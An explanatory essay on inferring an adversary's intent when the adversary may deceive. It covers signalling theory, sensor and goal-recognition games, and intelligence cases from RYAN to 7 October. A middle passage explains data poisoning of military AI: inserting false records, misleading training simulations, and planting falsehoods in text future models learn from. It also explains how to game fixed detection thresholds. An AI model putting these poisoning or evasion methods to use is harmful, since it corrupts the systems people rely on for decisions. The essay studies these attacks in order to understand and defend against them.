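Some of these results hold whatever the target wants. A blind attacker in the first version of the aircraft game loses at most six aircraft on average, even if the defender is confused or has some unrelated aim. The new-progress rule puts at least ten units at East for any target that eventually arrives there, regardless of the 60% estimate. If the observer has misjudged which goal is likelier, the rule still protects the goal the observer chose, though that may be the wrong one. Predictions about the target's behaviour are less secure, because the defender will show its decoy 42% of the time only if it knows the sensors and the losses and calculates correctly.

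The observer also has to know its own situation. Suppose the attacker thinks that q is 0.6, but the defender has improved its camouflage and q is really 0.3. The attacker hopes to save 0.08 aircraft by trusting its sensors, but it could lose an extra 0.58 if the defender always shows a decoy. An attacker that is unsure about q may therefore prefer the coin unless it is fairly confident that the condition holds. A common shortcut is to act as if the most likely situation were certain. *Deception in two-player zero-sum stochastic games*, a thesis on war games, shows that this is not optimal in general when the opponent can influence what the observer sees.

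The long-run results for repeated games depend on what each side knows about the other. Aumann and Maschler assume that the target knows the observer's starting beliefs. *A 2-Person Game with Lack of Information on 1½ Sides* shows that if the target is unsure of those beliefs, Aumann and Maschler's results no longer hold, and the game may not have a value, meaning a payoff that the target can guarantee and the observer can keep it from exceeding. The results also depend on how the target judges its payoffs over time. The smuggler cares about average earnings, but other targets may care about whether they keep succeeding from time to time. Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025) proved that, for a broad class of long-run payoffs, the most the target can guarantee still follows Aumann and Maschler's formula. But they found an example with no value, so the observer can't always hold the target to that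 amount.

A more basic problem is that the observer's list of possible goals may omit the real one. *Strategic Concealment of Environment Representations in Competitive Games* (2025) points out that if the observer gives a possibility zero probability at the start, Bayes' rule keeps it at zero throughout the game. In the earlier example of a target walking to an unlisted warehouse, the new-progress rule would send seven units to East, two to West and none to the warehouse. Allowing for more goals makes the calculations harder. Rostobaya and colleagues' method handles only two goals, while Pan and colleagues' handles more, but in the worst case the size of the latter's calculation grows exponentially with the number of steps.

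Finally, few real conflicts are completely zero-sum, so an observer that ignores everything an enemy shows it may miss something both sides want it to know. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller who knows which of two products would suit a customer better. The customer will buy at most one, and the seller only wants to make a sale. The seller has no reason to lie about which product is better, and telling the truth raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, two hostile governments might both want to prevent an accidental war, and could truthfully tell each other which of two incidents was a mistake.

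Shared interests don't help when every kind of target wants the observer to reach the same conclusion. An army preparing to invade wants its neighbour to believe it is only on an exercise, and so does an army that really is on one. If neither army loses anything by saying so, both will say it, and the neighbour learns nothing. The neighbour would need to see the army do something that would hamper an invasion more than an exercise, such as sending its ammunition home.

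## Which evidence is hard for the target to fake?

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices. The army's claim to be on an exercise is a signal, and the departing ammunition is an index. A deceiver can send a signal as easily as an honest actor can. An index is evidence that the observer believes is tied to the truth and can't be manipulated by the target. Snyder, in *Robert Jervis* (2000), explains that an index may be hard to fake because faking it would take too many resources or because it is too much a part of what the actor is.

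What counts as an index depends on the observer's theory of the target. Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) gives the example of riots in a rival country. A leader who believes that governments start wars to distract their citizens will treat the riots as an index of aggression, since the rival is unlikely to stage them to mislead observers. A leader who doubts this theory will ignore them. If the theory is wrong, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the riots are worthless as evidence of intent, even though nobody faked them.

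### When a cost separates the honest from the hostile

In economics, Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) makes a similar argument about job applicants. An employer can't observe how productive applicants are before hiring them, so it has to judge them by things it can see, such as their education. If education is harder for less able people, there may be an amount that only the able find worth acquiring. Having that much education would then be evidence of ability, even if it taught them nothing useful.

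The same reasoning applies to the army at the border. Suppose that convincing the neighbour it is on an exercise is worth 3 to an army that really is on one, because both sides can stand down, and 10 to an invader, because it gains surprise. The last two columns show what each army would gain overall if the neighbour believed it:

| What the army does | Cost if exercising | Cost if invading | Net gain if exercising | Net gain if invading |
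| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Says it is on an exercise | 0 | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| Pays for a lavish peace conference | 5 | 5 | −2 | 5 |
| Sends a third of its ammunition home | 0.5 | 4 | 2.5 | 6 |
| Sends nearly all of it home | 1 | 12 | 2 | −2 |

Only the last action separates the two armies, because the honest army gains more than it loses by taking it, while the invader loses more than it gains. Sending a third of the ammunition home hurts the invader eight times as much as the exercising army, but the invader would still do it. The conference is so expensive that only an invader would find it worth the money, so holding it would suggest an invasion rather than reassure the neighbour. If surprise were worth 20 instead of 10, the invader would take the last action too, and the neighbour could no longer use it to distinguish the armies.

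Much of the work on costly signals in international relations deals with threats. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two kinds of signal. Leaders can sink costs, for example by paying to mobilise troops, or tie their hands by creating a penalty they will suffer only if they fail to follow through, such as voters' anger over a broken promise. In the equilibria of Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either kind.

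This result only partly applies to a target that is hiding hostile plans. A sunk cost can demonstrate resolve even if it is the same for everyone, because a state that cares more about the disputed territory will spend more to be taken seriously. When a state is trying to reassure others, a deceiver may have the most to gain from being believed, as in the table. Tying hands is more promising, because a government that publicly guarantees a border faces a penalty only if it attacks. But the penalty has to exceed the value of surprise, and a government that controls its own press may not fear its voters much.

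Words alone can also be informative if the reaction to them could harm the speaker. Trager (2010) argues in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* that threats can convey information because they risk a wider breach in relations, which a less resolved state would rather avoid. An observer therefore has more reason to believe a threat than a denial.

Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds costs paid in instalments and costs the sender can later reduce. In Quek's experiments, all four types could make a signal more credible when costs were high, but only reducible costs could when costs were low.

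Real leaders may not respond to an adversary's sacrifices as these models predict. Yarhi-Milo examined more than 30,000 documents on British views of Nazi Germany and American views of the Soviet Union. Leaders sometimes ignored actions that required a sacrifice and gave more weight to vivid impressions, such as those from personal meetings, while intelligence agencies concentrated on weapons. Leaders who already distrusted an adversary could dismiss even a concession that required a sacrifice as a trick. A program that applies Bayes' rule would not be swayed by vivid impressions, but someone still has to specify how much a deceiver would lose by making a concession.

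### An index that the target knows about

Jervis also warned that an index can lose its value once the target learns that the observer relies on it. If the neighbour counts the ammunition trains leaving the border, an invader can send away trains full of sand. Sending them away then costs the invader perhaps 2 instead of 12, so the action no longer distinguishes the two armies. The trick is also more rewarding because the neighbour trusts the index.

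Algorithms can make deception easier because they may rely on a fixed list of indicators. Jacob Simpson's *Operations in deception* (2020), in the Australian defence journal The Forge, describes an enemy program that treats a sudden rise in military transport flights as a sign of attack. An air force that discovered the threshold could stay below it. If the usual number is 30 flights a day and the alarm sounds at 40, the air force can fly 39 a day for a month and move 270 extra loads. A sequential test like those described earlier would probably detect the steady excess, unless the program kept updating its baseline. In that case, Simpson points out, the target can raise its activity gradually until the program treats the higher level as normal.

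An observer can keep its indicators secret, but acting on them may reveal them. It can also watch for things the plan requires, such as real ammunition near the border.

### Ten informers who agree

More sources help if they are independent. Suppose a convoy is equally likely to be heading for East or West, and each informer names the right destination 80% of the time. One informer who says "East" provides a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2, or 4, which makes East 80% likely. If a second informer also says "East" and makes mistakes independently of the first, the ratios multiply to 16 and the probability rises to 94%. If the second informer is only repeating the first, the ratio is still 4.

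Now suppose there is one chance in ten that a West-bound convoy controls all the informers and has every one of them say "East". (An East-bound convoy leaves them alone.)

| Informers, all saying "East" | Probability of East if they are independent | Probability of East if a West-bound convoy may control them all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80% | 74% |
| 2 | 94% | 82% |
| 3 | 98% | 83% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 77% |
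| 10 | 99.9999% | 52% |

After the third informer, each additional one who agrees makes the observer less confident. Ten honest informers who are each right 80% of the time will all name the right destination only 11% of the time, while ten informers controlled by the target always agree. Complete agreement is therefore almost as likely to come from deception as from the truth.

A more careful deceiver would have two of the ten informers say "West". If the deceiver imitated honest disagreement perfectly, the observer could become more confident again, but never more than 91% sure of East, no matter how many informers it recruited. If every West-bound convoy could do this, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the informers would be useless.

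The result is very different if the convoy has to corrupt each informer separately, with one chance in ten of success each time. East is then 89% likely if two informers report it, and 99.997% likely if ten do. Two sources can make unrelated mistakes and still depend on the same deceiver, so the observer needs to ask who could have controlled both. A satellite image and an intercepted message are a better pair than two intercepted messages if the target would need different people and equipment to fake them. The mixed pair is no better if the target knows when the satellite passes and lets its enemy hear the message.

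### Choosing where to look

The target can also decide which evidence the observer gets. Large ships carry a tracking system that reports their position, and a fishing vessel's path looks quite different from a cargo ship's. A vessel that wants to fish illegally can switch its tracker off. In *Sensor-Reveal Games*, Hespanha and Garagić model this as a game in which the vessel chooses both whether to break the law and which sensor the patrol will see. Switching the tracker off is risky for the vessel, because rescuers use the same system to find ships in trouble. Doing so can also be strong evidence of illegal fishing.

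Suppose the vessel gains 4 from an illegal catch, loses 10 if caught, and gains 1 when a false alarm wastes the patrol's time. The patrol considers false alarms and missed offences equally bad. With the tracker on, the patrol's test flags 5% of honest voyages and misses 10% of illegal ones. With the tracker off, the patrol has only satellite images, and its test flags 30% of honest voyages and misses 40% of illegal ones. According to Hespanha and Garagić's formulas, the vessel fishes illegally on 5% of voyages with the tracker on and 33% with it off.

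The vessel gains only about 0.17 from switching off its tracker, much less than these figures suggest, because the patrol responds by relying on its test 63% of the time instead of 44%. If the added danger at sea outweighs this gain, the vessel leaves the tracker on. If the patrol didn't adjust, switching off to fish illegally would be worth about 1.3. The patrol therefore benefits from treating a missing track as evidence, even though the track itself would be better evidence.

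Hespanha and Garagić show that if the patrol doesn't know what the vessel gains or fears, it can learn a policy from vessels' past behavior. But vessels that are never caught would distort the patrol's records, as undiscovered intruders did in the network example.

An observer that can place its own sensors has to decide whether to hide them. In *Smooth Information Gathering in Two-Player Noncooperative Games*, Palafox, Milzman and colleagues (2025) study a defender who divides a fixed surveillance budget among three directions from which an attack on a tower might come. They assume the worst case, in which the attacker knows how the defender divided the budget and whether the defender received a warning. The defender also learns from the absence of a warning, because it makes an attack from the well-watched directions less likely.

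A simplified version shows how much the defender gains by hiding its camera. Suppose an attacker can come from three directions, and the defender has one camera that always detects an attacker coming from the direction it covers. If the attacker knows where the camera points, it picks one of the other two directions at random, and the defender guesses right half the time. If the defender hides the camera and chooses its direction at random, the camera detects the attacker one time in three. Otherwise, the defender can rule out the covered direction and guess between the other two, so it is right two-thirds of the time overall.

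Even a hidden sensor fails if the target finds it and can feed it false signals. During the Vietnam War, US forces used sensors in the jungles of Laos to track North Vietnamese supply movements, but the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the system as easily spoofed.

### Making the goals come apart earlier

An observer who can change the map can make a target reveal its goal sooner. Keren and colleagues introduced this approach, called goal recognition design. *Game-theoretic Goal Recognition Models with Applications to Security Domains*, by Ang, Chan and colleagues, describes a small grid in which one possible goal lies on a shortest route to another. A target can walk all four steps to the nearer goal without revealing which of the two it wants. If the observer blocks three particular moves, the target can take at most two steps before its goal is clear.

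On the grid from the earlier sections, the observer could build a fence up the middle column, from just above the start to well beyond the goals. West and East are still ten steps from the start, so honest travellers lose nothing. But the shortest path between the two goals now leads back through the start, which increases its length from 8 to 20. The radius of maximum probability around West rises from 4 to

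(20 + 10 − 10) / 2 = 10

and the target reveals its goal with its first step to either side. This works against deceptive targets too, because no detour can get around the radius.

The observer does need to know where the gaps in its own fence are. Suppose the target has found one three squares up. It steps right, walks up to the gap and crosses, reaching West in 12 steps. Just before it crosses, an observer using the softmax with β = 1 considers East 99.97% likely, because it thinks the target would have to go back to the start to reach West. Without the fence, the same observer would have put East at 88%. The fence still gives the observer more warning than the open grid would (seven steps instead of four), but it also makes an easy feint far more convincing.

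A target that controls part of the map can use the same calculation to shorten the observer's warning. If it opens a gate in the fence, level with the two goals, the distance between them falls back to eight and the observer again gets four steps of warning.

Early work on goal recognition design assumed that the target would take an efficient route and ignore the observer. Ang and colleagues instead let the observer block a limited number of moves and then play a game against a target that knows it is being watched. At each step, the observer chooses a goal to protect and the target chooses where to go. Finding the best moves to block is slow on large maps, but their faster approximate method came close to the best result in experiments. Their observer considers only the target's current position, so it ignores any earlier detours. Ang and colleagues leave open whether an observer that used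 the whole route could do better.

Observers can also provoke a response instead of waiting for one. The neighbour in the border example could ask the exercising army to admit inspectors. Suppose an honest army refuses 30% of the time, because it has other secrets or dislikes being ordered about, and an invader refuses 90% of the time. If the probability of invasion was 10%, a refusal raises it to 25% and an acceptance lowers it to 1.6%. In 2018, DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced COMPASS, a programme to develop software that would help commanders clarify an adversary's intent by studying its responses to different stimuli.

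A good probe must be harder for a hostile target to answer innocently than for an honest target. A demand for inspections fails this test if the inspectors see only what the army chooses to show them, because an army planning to invade will also let them in. The demand may also make an army feel threatened and start preparing for a war it had not planned.

### Poisoned data

A target that can change the observer's data can deceive the observer without moving. In data poisoning, the target alters the examples from which a program learns. Suppose a program has 135 records of a certain pattern of radio traffic, and 90 of them came before an attack. When the pattern next appears, the program will estimate the chance of attack at 67%. If an intruder inserts 100 false records in which the pattern appeared and no attack followed, the estimate falls to 38%.

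An enemy may not need to break into the database to poison the data. Simpson points out that nobody has data from future wars, so developers will have to train military programs largely on simulations. These reflect what the developers believe about the enemy, so an enemy that misleads them in effect gets them to poison their own data. The advantage may not last long, because a program that keeps learning can correct itself once the fighting starts, but surprise is most useful at the start of a war.

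The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) argues that the United States should secretly corrupt the data behind its adversaries' AI systems. The institute's *Year Ahead 2026* warns that such attacks are hard to contain because military and civilian users share and reuse the same datasets. The incentive to poison data is also growing as militaries adopt AI. *The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026) notes that the US military uses its Maven system for targeting decisions in the conflict with Iran, and that Russia, China and Israel are adopting AI systems to support their own decisions.

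A target can tamper with public text more easily than with a military database. According to OODA Loop's *Information Integrity Is a National Security Must*, recent reporting suggests that Russia is trying to plant falsehoods in the online material that AI systems consume, so that future models will repeat them. An analyst who checked one such model's answer against another's could get the same planted claim from both.

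### Fabricated evidence

Krohley writes in *Anchoring Intelligence* (2025) that a single AI system can run thousands of false accounts, each with its own character and posting history. It can also produce satellite images of deployments that never happened. Ten informers who agree may now be one program, which can easily add a few who disagree.

When forgery is easy, genuine evidence also becomes less useful. Suppose a video of troops loading live ammunition appears before half of all attacks, but in only 1% of peaceful months. If the probability of attack was 10% beforehand, such a video raises it to 85%. If there is also a 25% chance in any given month that someone, not necessarily the target, will post a convincing fake, the same video raises it to only 21%.

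US officials describe a similar loss of confidence. In Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026), a counter-intelligence official predicts that every source of information will become more suspect. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, recalls AI-generated pranks by his own staff that outsiders probably couldn't have recognised as fake. Simpson thinks the main aim of attacking an enemy's AI is to create this distrust, and suggests that one successful deception might permanently damage the enemy's trust in its system.

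Physical decoys are still useful. Ukraine has used wooden copies of rocket launchers to attract Russian missiles. A wooden launcher may look real on a drone's camera, but it has no warm engine and no crew bringing fuel. To deceive an observer who checks appearance, heat and crew activity, the target has to fake all three, which makes the decoy more expensive.

Defenders are trying to make their data more trustworthy. Bradley says that the US government is putting considerable effort into protecting its data from attacks by AI agents. One general approach is to record provenance, meaning where a piece of data came from and who has changed it since. For example, a camera can attach a digital signature to each picture so that any later change is detectable. This helps against forged images and altered records, provided the target hasn't stolen the camera's key. It doesn't help against decoys,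 because a photograph of a wooden launcher is authentic and its signature is valid.

Krohley wants the US military to use AI to filter out synthetic material, but argues that the military also needs observation by people on the spot, which he calls ground truth. He says these observers should interpret what they see, not just collect data, and report it in a consistent form that AI systems can use. Krohley, who runs a consultancy and specialises in intelligence analysis, calls human observation the only reliable way to separate real information from noise.

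Human observers can detect some deceptions that fake online content can't hide. Someone standing beside a decoy launcher, for example, can knock on it and find that it is wood. But the target can also bribe observers, keep them away or stage a scene for them, and a person at the border can see ammunition without knowing what the target's general plans to do with it. Human observers are most useful when the target would have to deceive them separately from the cameras and radio receivers. Their reports add very little if they depend on a guide supplied by the target.

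## How has intent inference performed in war and intelligence?

VRYAN, a Soviet computer model, was an early attempt to automate warning of an attack. Its name is a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack". The KGB, the Soviet security service, began using it in 1979. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"*, a secret 1990 review written for the White House by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board and made public in 2015.

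The model held 40,000 weighted pieces of data on military, political and economic strength, which reportedly reflected the factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour force and currency reserves. The model then calculated Soviet power as a percentage of American power. The experts believed that the Soviet Union would be safe from a first strike at 60%, comfortable at 70% and dangerously inferior below 40%. By 1984 the figure had fallen to 45%.

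The KGB wanted to know whether the United States would attack, but the model scored only Soviet strength relative to American strength. It relied on the assumption that the Americans might be tempted to strike if they gained decisive superiority. A stagnant Soviet economy would lower the score whatever Washington was planning. If the assumption was wrong, the score was about as likely to fall whether or not the United States planned to attack, giving a likelihood ratio close to 1.

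The Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, reportedly received the model's results once a month. The Board could not establish how much they influenced the Politburo's thinking, and found no evidence of military plans tied to the score. It suspected that a model presented as a numerical measure of the strategic balance would have appealed to the Politburo's members because almost all of them had trained as engineers.

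### How the KGB collected its own alarm

RYAN, the more common form of the name, also refers to a worldwide search for signs of a coming attack. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told its officers at a conference that the new US administration was actively preparing for war. The KGB then gave its offices abroad lists of things to watch. *Forecasting Nuclear War* (Schaefer, Jones and Fischer) describes a telegram sent to London in February 1983 that asked for information on blood bank stocks, possible evacuation sites and the heads of churches and banks. Officers in the United States had to track movements of gold, fine jewellery and rare paintings. By 1986 the list had grown to 292 indicators, some about the White House car park.

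Some of this was sensible. The watchers found the aircraft from which a US president would command a nuclear war, and Jones thinks the full catalogue looks more rational than earlier accounts suggested. The KGB also required a report every two weeks even if there was nothing new, which is good practice in principle because an observer who hears only about alarming events can't learn from their absence.

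Officers knew what Moscow wanted to hear. According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, none of the political officers working on the task in London believed an attack was imminent. Two of them told their chief so, and felt the office was partly to blame because it had sent alarmist reports to satisfy headquarters. Oleg Gordievsky, a senior KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, described a vicious circle in which officers reported alarming information they didn't believe, and Moscow became alarmed and asked for more.

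A hypothetical example shows how much harm this can do. Suppose an honest office sends an alarming report in 60% of fortnights before an attack and in 20% of ordinary ones, so its alarm has a likelihood ratio of 3. An office under pressure sends one in 95% of fortnights before an attack and in 90% of ordinary ones, for a ratio of only 1.06. Now suppose the prior probability of attack is one in a thousand, and ten offices under pressure sound the alarm in the same fortnight. If headquarters treats them as honest and independent, it will raise the probability to 98%, when the correct figure is 0.17%.

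### Able Archer and the argument about it

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which officers practised the release of nuclear weapons. Several indicators in the RYAN catalogue would have appeared during it or the larger manoeuvres around it. US aircraft flew 16,000 troops to Europe under radio silence, staff put on chemical protective gear, and commanders used a new message format for nuclear orders. Some US aircraft taxied out of their hangars with dummy warheads. Such an exercise deliberately imitates an attack, so it is hard to distinguish the two using a list of things that happen before an attack.

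The Americans had also planted some of the evidence through double agents, who passed chosen material to Soviet intelligence. The FBI noted that some of this material could be read as showing that the United States was able and willing to strike first. Whatever their purpose, these operations gave Soviet intelligence false leads that pointed towards the hypothesis it already held.

Soviet air forces in Germany and Poland went on heightened alert during the exercise. The Board concluded that the Soviet fear was real and that the two countries' relations might have been on a "hair trigger". The National Security Archive (2015), a research organisation that spent 12 years trying to get the Board's review released, agrees.

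In *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?*, Colom Piella (2024) disagrees, arguing from files of the Stasi, the East German security service, that RYAN was still only a project in 1983. It began to operate in 1984 and perhaps never worked fully, so it could not have reported a NATO attack during Able Archer. Gordievsky remembered receiving a telegram on 8 or 9 November about an alert at American bases, but nobody has been able to verify it. Colom Piella concludes that there was no nuclear crisis but accepts that some Soviet military movements at the time remain unexplained.

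The two accounts can be reconciled, because KGB offices could send alarming reports before anyone in Moscow had a working system for combining them. The documents collected by Schaefer and colleagues fit this explanation. The KGB had seven binders of possible indicators in October 1983, but the Stasi did not begin systematic collection until 1985. There therefore seems to be fairly good evidence that RYAN encouraged false alarms, but much weaker evidence that those alarms nearly caused a war.

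*Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) records talks in August 1984 at which KGB officers described a new system of indicators to the Stasi. Lev Shapkin, a KGB deputy director, worried about "the problem of not getting deceived" by indicators. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence, wanted constant checks on whether there really was a crisis, and later called the programme an expensive waste of time. The monthly reports nevertheless continued until at least April 1989. By 1986 the Stasi could cover 226 of the 292 indicators to some degree, but no attack ever came, so nobody knows how many would have given warning of one.

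US analysts, in turn, had to judge whether Soviet leaders really feared an attack or were pretending to, so as to stop NATO from deploying new missiles. In two 1984 estimates, analysts strongly judged that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict. The Board thought this far too confident, given how little the United States knew about decisions in the Kremlin. If Colom Piella is right, the analysts may have been closer to the truth about Able Archer than the Board allowed, though a correct guess wouldn't justify their certainty. The relevant Soviet archives are still closed, so it is hard to judge how well either side did.

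### Forecasting Taliban attacks

Raven Sentry, a system that US forces used in Afghanistan from 2020, had a narrower task and many real attacks to learn from. Thomas Spahr, a US Army colonel, described it in the journal *Parameters* in 2024. The system looked for conditions that had preceded insurgent attacks on district and provincial centres. Its unclassified data included records of past attacks, news and social media, commercial satellite images, the weather and the phase of the moon.

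By October 2020 Raven Sentry had reached about 70% accuracy, which Spahr considered similar to that of human analysts, though the program was much faster. A 2024 article in *The Economist* described the figure as the share of the program's confident warnings that were followed by an attack. That share doesn't measure how many attacks came without a warning, and it is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same places would have been attacked anyway. If insurgents attacked a district on half of all dark, dry summer nights, a program that used only the calendar could be right half the time.

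Some of the evidence the system used would have been hard to fake. The Taliban could have attacked on a bright night to evade its predictions, but the moonlight would have made their fighters easier to see. But they could have misled it by avoiding their usual staging areas, or by gathering there without attacking. The system stopped running when US forces left in 2021, so there was little time to see whether an enemy that knew about it would adapt. Spahr expected future enemies to learn to trick such programs, as Iraqi insurgents had learned to burn tyres to interfere with the sensors on US helicopters.

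Better evidence on newer systems would require a similar record of warnings and outcomes. Maven helps the US military choose targets, but finding a rocket launcher is a different task from predicting whether its crew will fire. Public claims about such systems are mostly about speed and the number of targets. These measures can show that a system is useful to a headquarters, but not how often it correctly infers an enemy's plans, let alone how well it does so when the enemy has deliberately corrupted its data.

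### Israel in 1973

In the first days of October 1973, Israeli intelligence saw Egyptian forces massing along the Suez Canal and Syrian forces facing the Golan Heights. The families of Soviet advisers were leaving both countries. Egypt said its troops were on their annual exercise, and it demobilised some reservists to support the story. It hid its decision to attack even from most of its own officers until the last moment.

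In 1973, Israeli military intelligence judged war unlikely because it believed that Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft that could strike Israel's airbases, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Israelis later called this belief "the conception". It was based on good sources and had probably once been true. But in late 1972 President Sadat decided on a more limited war that did not require the aircraft, in which his army would cross the Suez Canal and stay under the protection of its anti-aircraft missiles. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October 1973. The Agranat Commission, the official Israeli inquiry, put much of the blame on analysts' persistence with the conception.

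The KGB had inferred hostile intent from American strength. Israeli analysts also wrongly inferred intent from capability when they concluded that Egypt had no hostile intent because it was weak.

With even a little doubt about the conception, the build-up should have raised an analyst's estimate of the probability of attack considerably. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure of the conception, which rules out an attack, and thinks an attack is as likely as not if the conception is wrong. The probability of attack is then 5%. If the build-up is five times as likely before an attack as during an exercise, seeing it raises that probability to 21% and should lower the analyst's confidence in the conception from 90% to 75%. But an analyst who is certain of the conception will keep the probability of attack at zero, however large the build-up.

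An earlier alarm had also strengthened the analysts' position. In the spring of 1973, Israel took costly precautions after similar signs, and no attack followed. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, had doubted the danger, and because he seemed to have been right, his view carried more weight in October.

### Ukraine in 2022

By February 2022 Russia had gathered more than 150,000 troops near Ukraine. Many were visible in commercial satellite images, so governments disagreed mainly about Russia's intent. The United States and Britain warned publicly that Russia was about to invade. French and German officials were much more doubtful, and Ukraine's own government played down the likelihood of a full-scale attack.

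Russia said its troops were on exercise and, on 15 February, announced that some were going home. It told few people about the decision to invade, and many of its soldiers did not know where they were going. The previous spring, it had assembled a large force near the border and then withdrawn part of it without invading, which made another bluff seem plausible.

General Thierry Burkhard, then head of the French armed forces, told *Le Monde* in March 2022 that French intelligence had thought conquering Ukraine would have a monstrous cost and that Russia had other options. The French were largely right about the cost but wrongly assumed that President Putin saw it too, much as a goal-recognition program is built on the assumption that the target shares its model of costs. The Americans and British apparently had better information about Russia's plans, so they had less need to guess from the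 costs. They were right about Russia's intent but badly overestimated its ability to carry out the plan. Many US officials expected Kyiv to fall within days.

In January 2022 US officials told Reuters that Russia had moved blood supplies towards the Ukrainian border, although a Ukrainian deputy defence minister denied it. The KGB had looked for a similar sign in London's civilian blood banks, but stocks there can change for many peaceful reasons. Blood for the wounded spoils within weeks and an exercise needs little of it, so its arrival beside an assembled army is much better evidence of a planned attack.

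### 7 October 2023

Before Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, Israeli intelligence had a copy of a Hamas plan, known in Israel as "Jericho Wall", for a large assault across the Gaza border. Hamas fighters had also trained for such raids. Officers who saw the plan mostly treated it as an ambition that Hamas could not yet carry out.

The Israeli army's own inquiries, presented in February 2025, found that it had believed Hamas wanted calm in Gaza, cared about economic benefits and was not seeking a full-scale war. Hamas reinforced this belief by staying out of recent fighting between Israel and Islamic Jihad, another armed group in Gaza. The army had also underestimated what Hamas could do. Planners expected a ground attack through at most eight points on the border, but Hamas had prepared more than 60 routes.

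In the hours before the Hamas-led attack of October 7, 2023, which killed about 1,200 people, Israeli intelligence noticed that some Hamas fighters had switched their phones to Israeli networks. Similar activity had come to nothing before, and officers found peaceful explanations for the switch.

Hamas concealed its decision to attack and the date much better than its methods. Israel had Hamas's actual plan, which would have been the most valuable document in many intelligence cases, and still misjudged the group's intent. A plan shows what an organisation has considered doing, but armies write many plans they never use. The plan's value as evidence of intent therefore depends on how often groups like Hamas train for assaults they don't intend to make.

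The inquiries also found that Hamas had nearly launched the attack on three earlier occasions. Each would have looked like a quiet day at the time, so the records would mislead a program trained on them, just as the undiscovered intruders did in the network example.

### A method for doubting the first explanation

CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed the analysis of competing hypotheses to stop analysts from clinging to a favourite explanation. The analyst draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, then scores each cell from −2 (the evidence is highly inconsistent with the hypothesis) to 2 (highly consistent). The analyst adds up only the negative scores for each hypothesis and prefers the one whose total is closest to zero.

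Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, give an example in which a hypothesis with four strongly supporting pieces of evidence and one strongly conflicting piece scores −2. It ranks below a hypothesis with almost no support and one mildly conflicting piece, which scores −1. The method also has no step for considering base rates.

In a test of the analysis of competing hypotheses, 50 British intelligence analysts received 12 facts about a captive and had to judge which of four tribes he came from. Half of them had just learned the method and had to use it. All the analysts knew how common each tribe was, and how common each fact was within each tribe. By Bayes' rule, the captive had a 46% chance of being from the Conda tribe and a 31% chance of being from the larger Dengo tribe. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*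 (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined how the same analysts had reached their answers.

| What analysts did | With the method | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Considered how well each fact separated the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Used the base rates | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

The method made analysts pay more attention to which facts were useful, but most of them then ignored how common the tribes were, and their probabilities were slightly less accurate than the other group's. Mandel and colleagues reduced the average error by 61% by adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up correctly, then averaging them across analysts.

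The test left out deception. In the story, the captive had taken a truth serum, so the analysts could trust all his answers. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) tested the method on evidence of uncertain quality and again found no support for the claim that it improves probability judgments. People using the method also gave weight to evidence that did not help distinguish between the hypotheses.

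A method that counts only inconsistencies has a further problem when the target is deceptive. Suppose the three hypotheses are peace, an open attack and a concealed attack. A quiet border is inconsistent with an open attack but consistent with the other two. Troop movements that could plausibly be an exercise are also consistent with both peace and a concealed attack. If the concealed-attack hypothesis is flexible enough to explain everything, it never gets a negative score, so the method can never reject it, and any small oddity that counts against peace will put it first. Bayes' rule would give it little weight if concealed attacks are rare.

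Averaging analysts' judgments cancels errors that differ from one analyst to another, but it doesn't correct the conception if they all believe it.

### How good are ordinary forecasts?

Famous failures are weak evidence of how well analysts do in ordinary work. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, checked 1,514 forecasts by 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government between 2005 and 2011. Each forecast had a numerical probability in the internal version of the report, and two outside experts determined what had happened.

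The forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened, was 0.074. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and someone who always said 50% would score 0.25. The forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best political experts in a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. The questions differed between the two studies, so this doesn't prove that the Canadians were better forecasters.

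The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. On average, their probabilities were about 13 percentage points away from the frequency with which events happened, mostly because they were too close to 50 percent. The analysts were more underconfident on difficult questions and on those that mattered most to policy. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017) examined 2,013 forecasts expressed in words such as "likely" and again found good calibration with some underconfidence.

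In their 2014 results, Mandel and Barnes left out forecasts with unclear outcomes, about a fifth of those with numerical probabilities. Including them as partial or unknown outcomes raised the Brier score only to 0.090. Treating the vaguest forecasts, those with words like "could", as 50% raised it to 0.097. The good result therefore doesn't seem to depend on which forecasts they left out.

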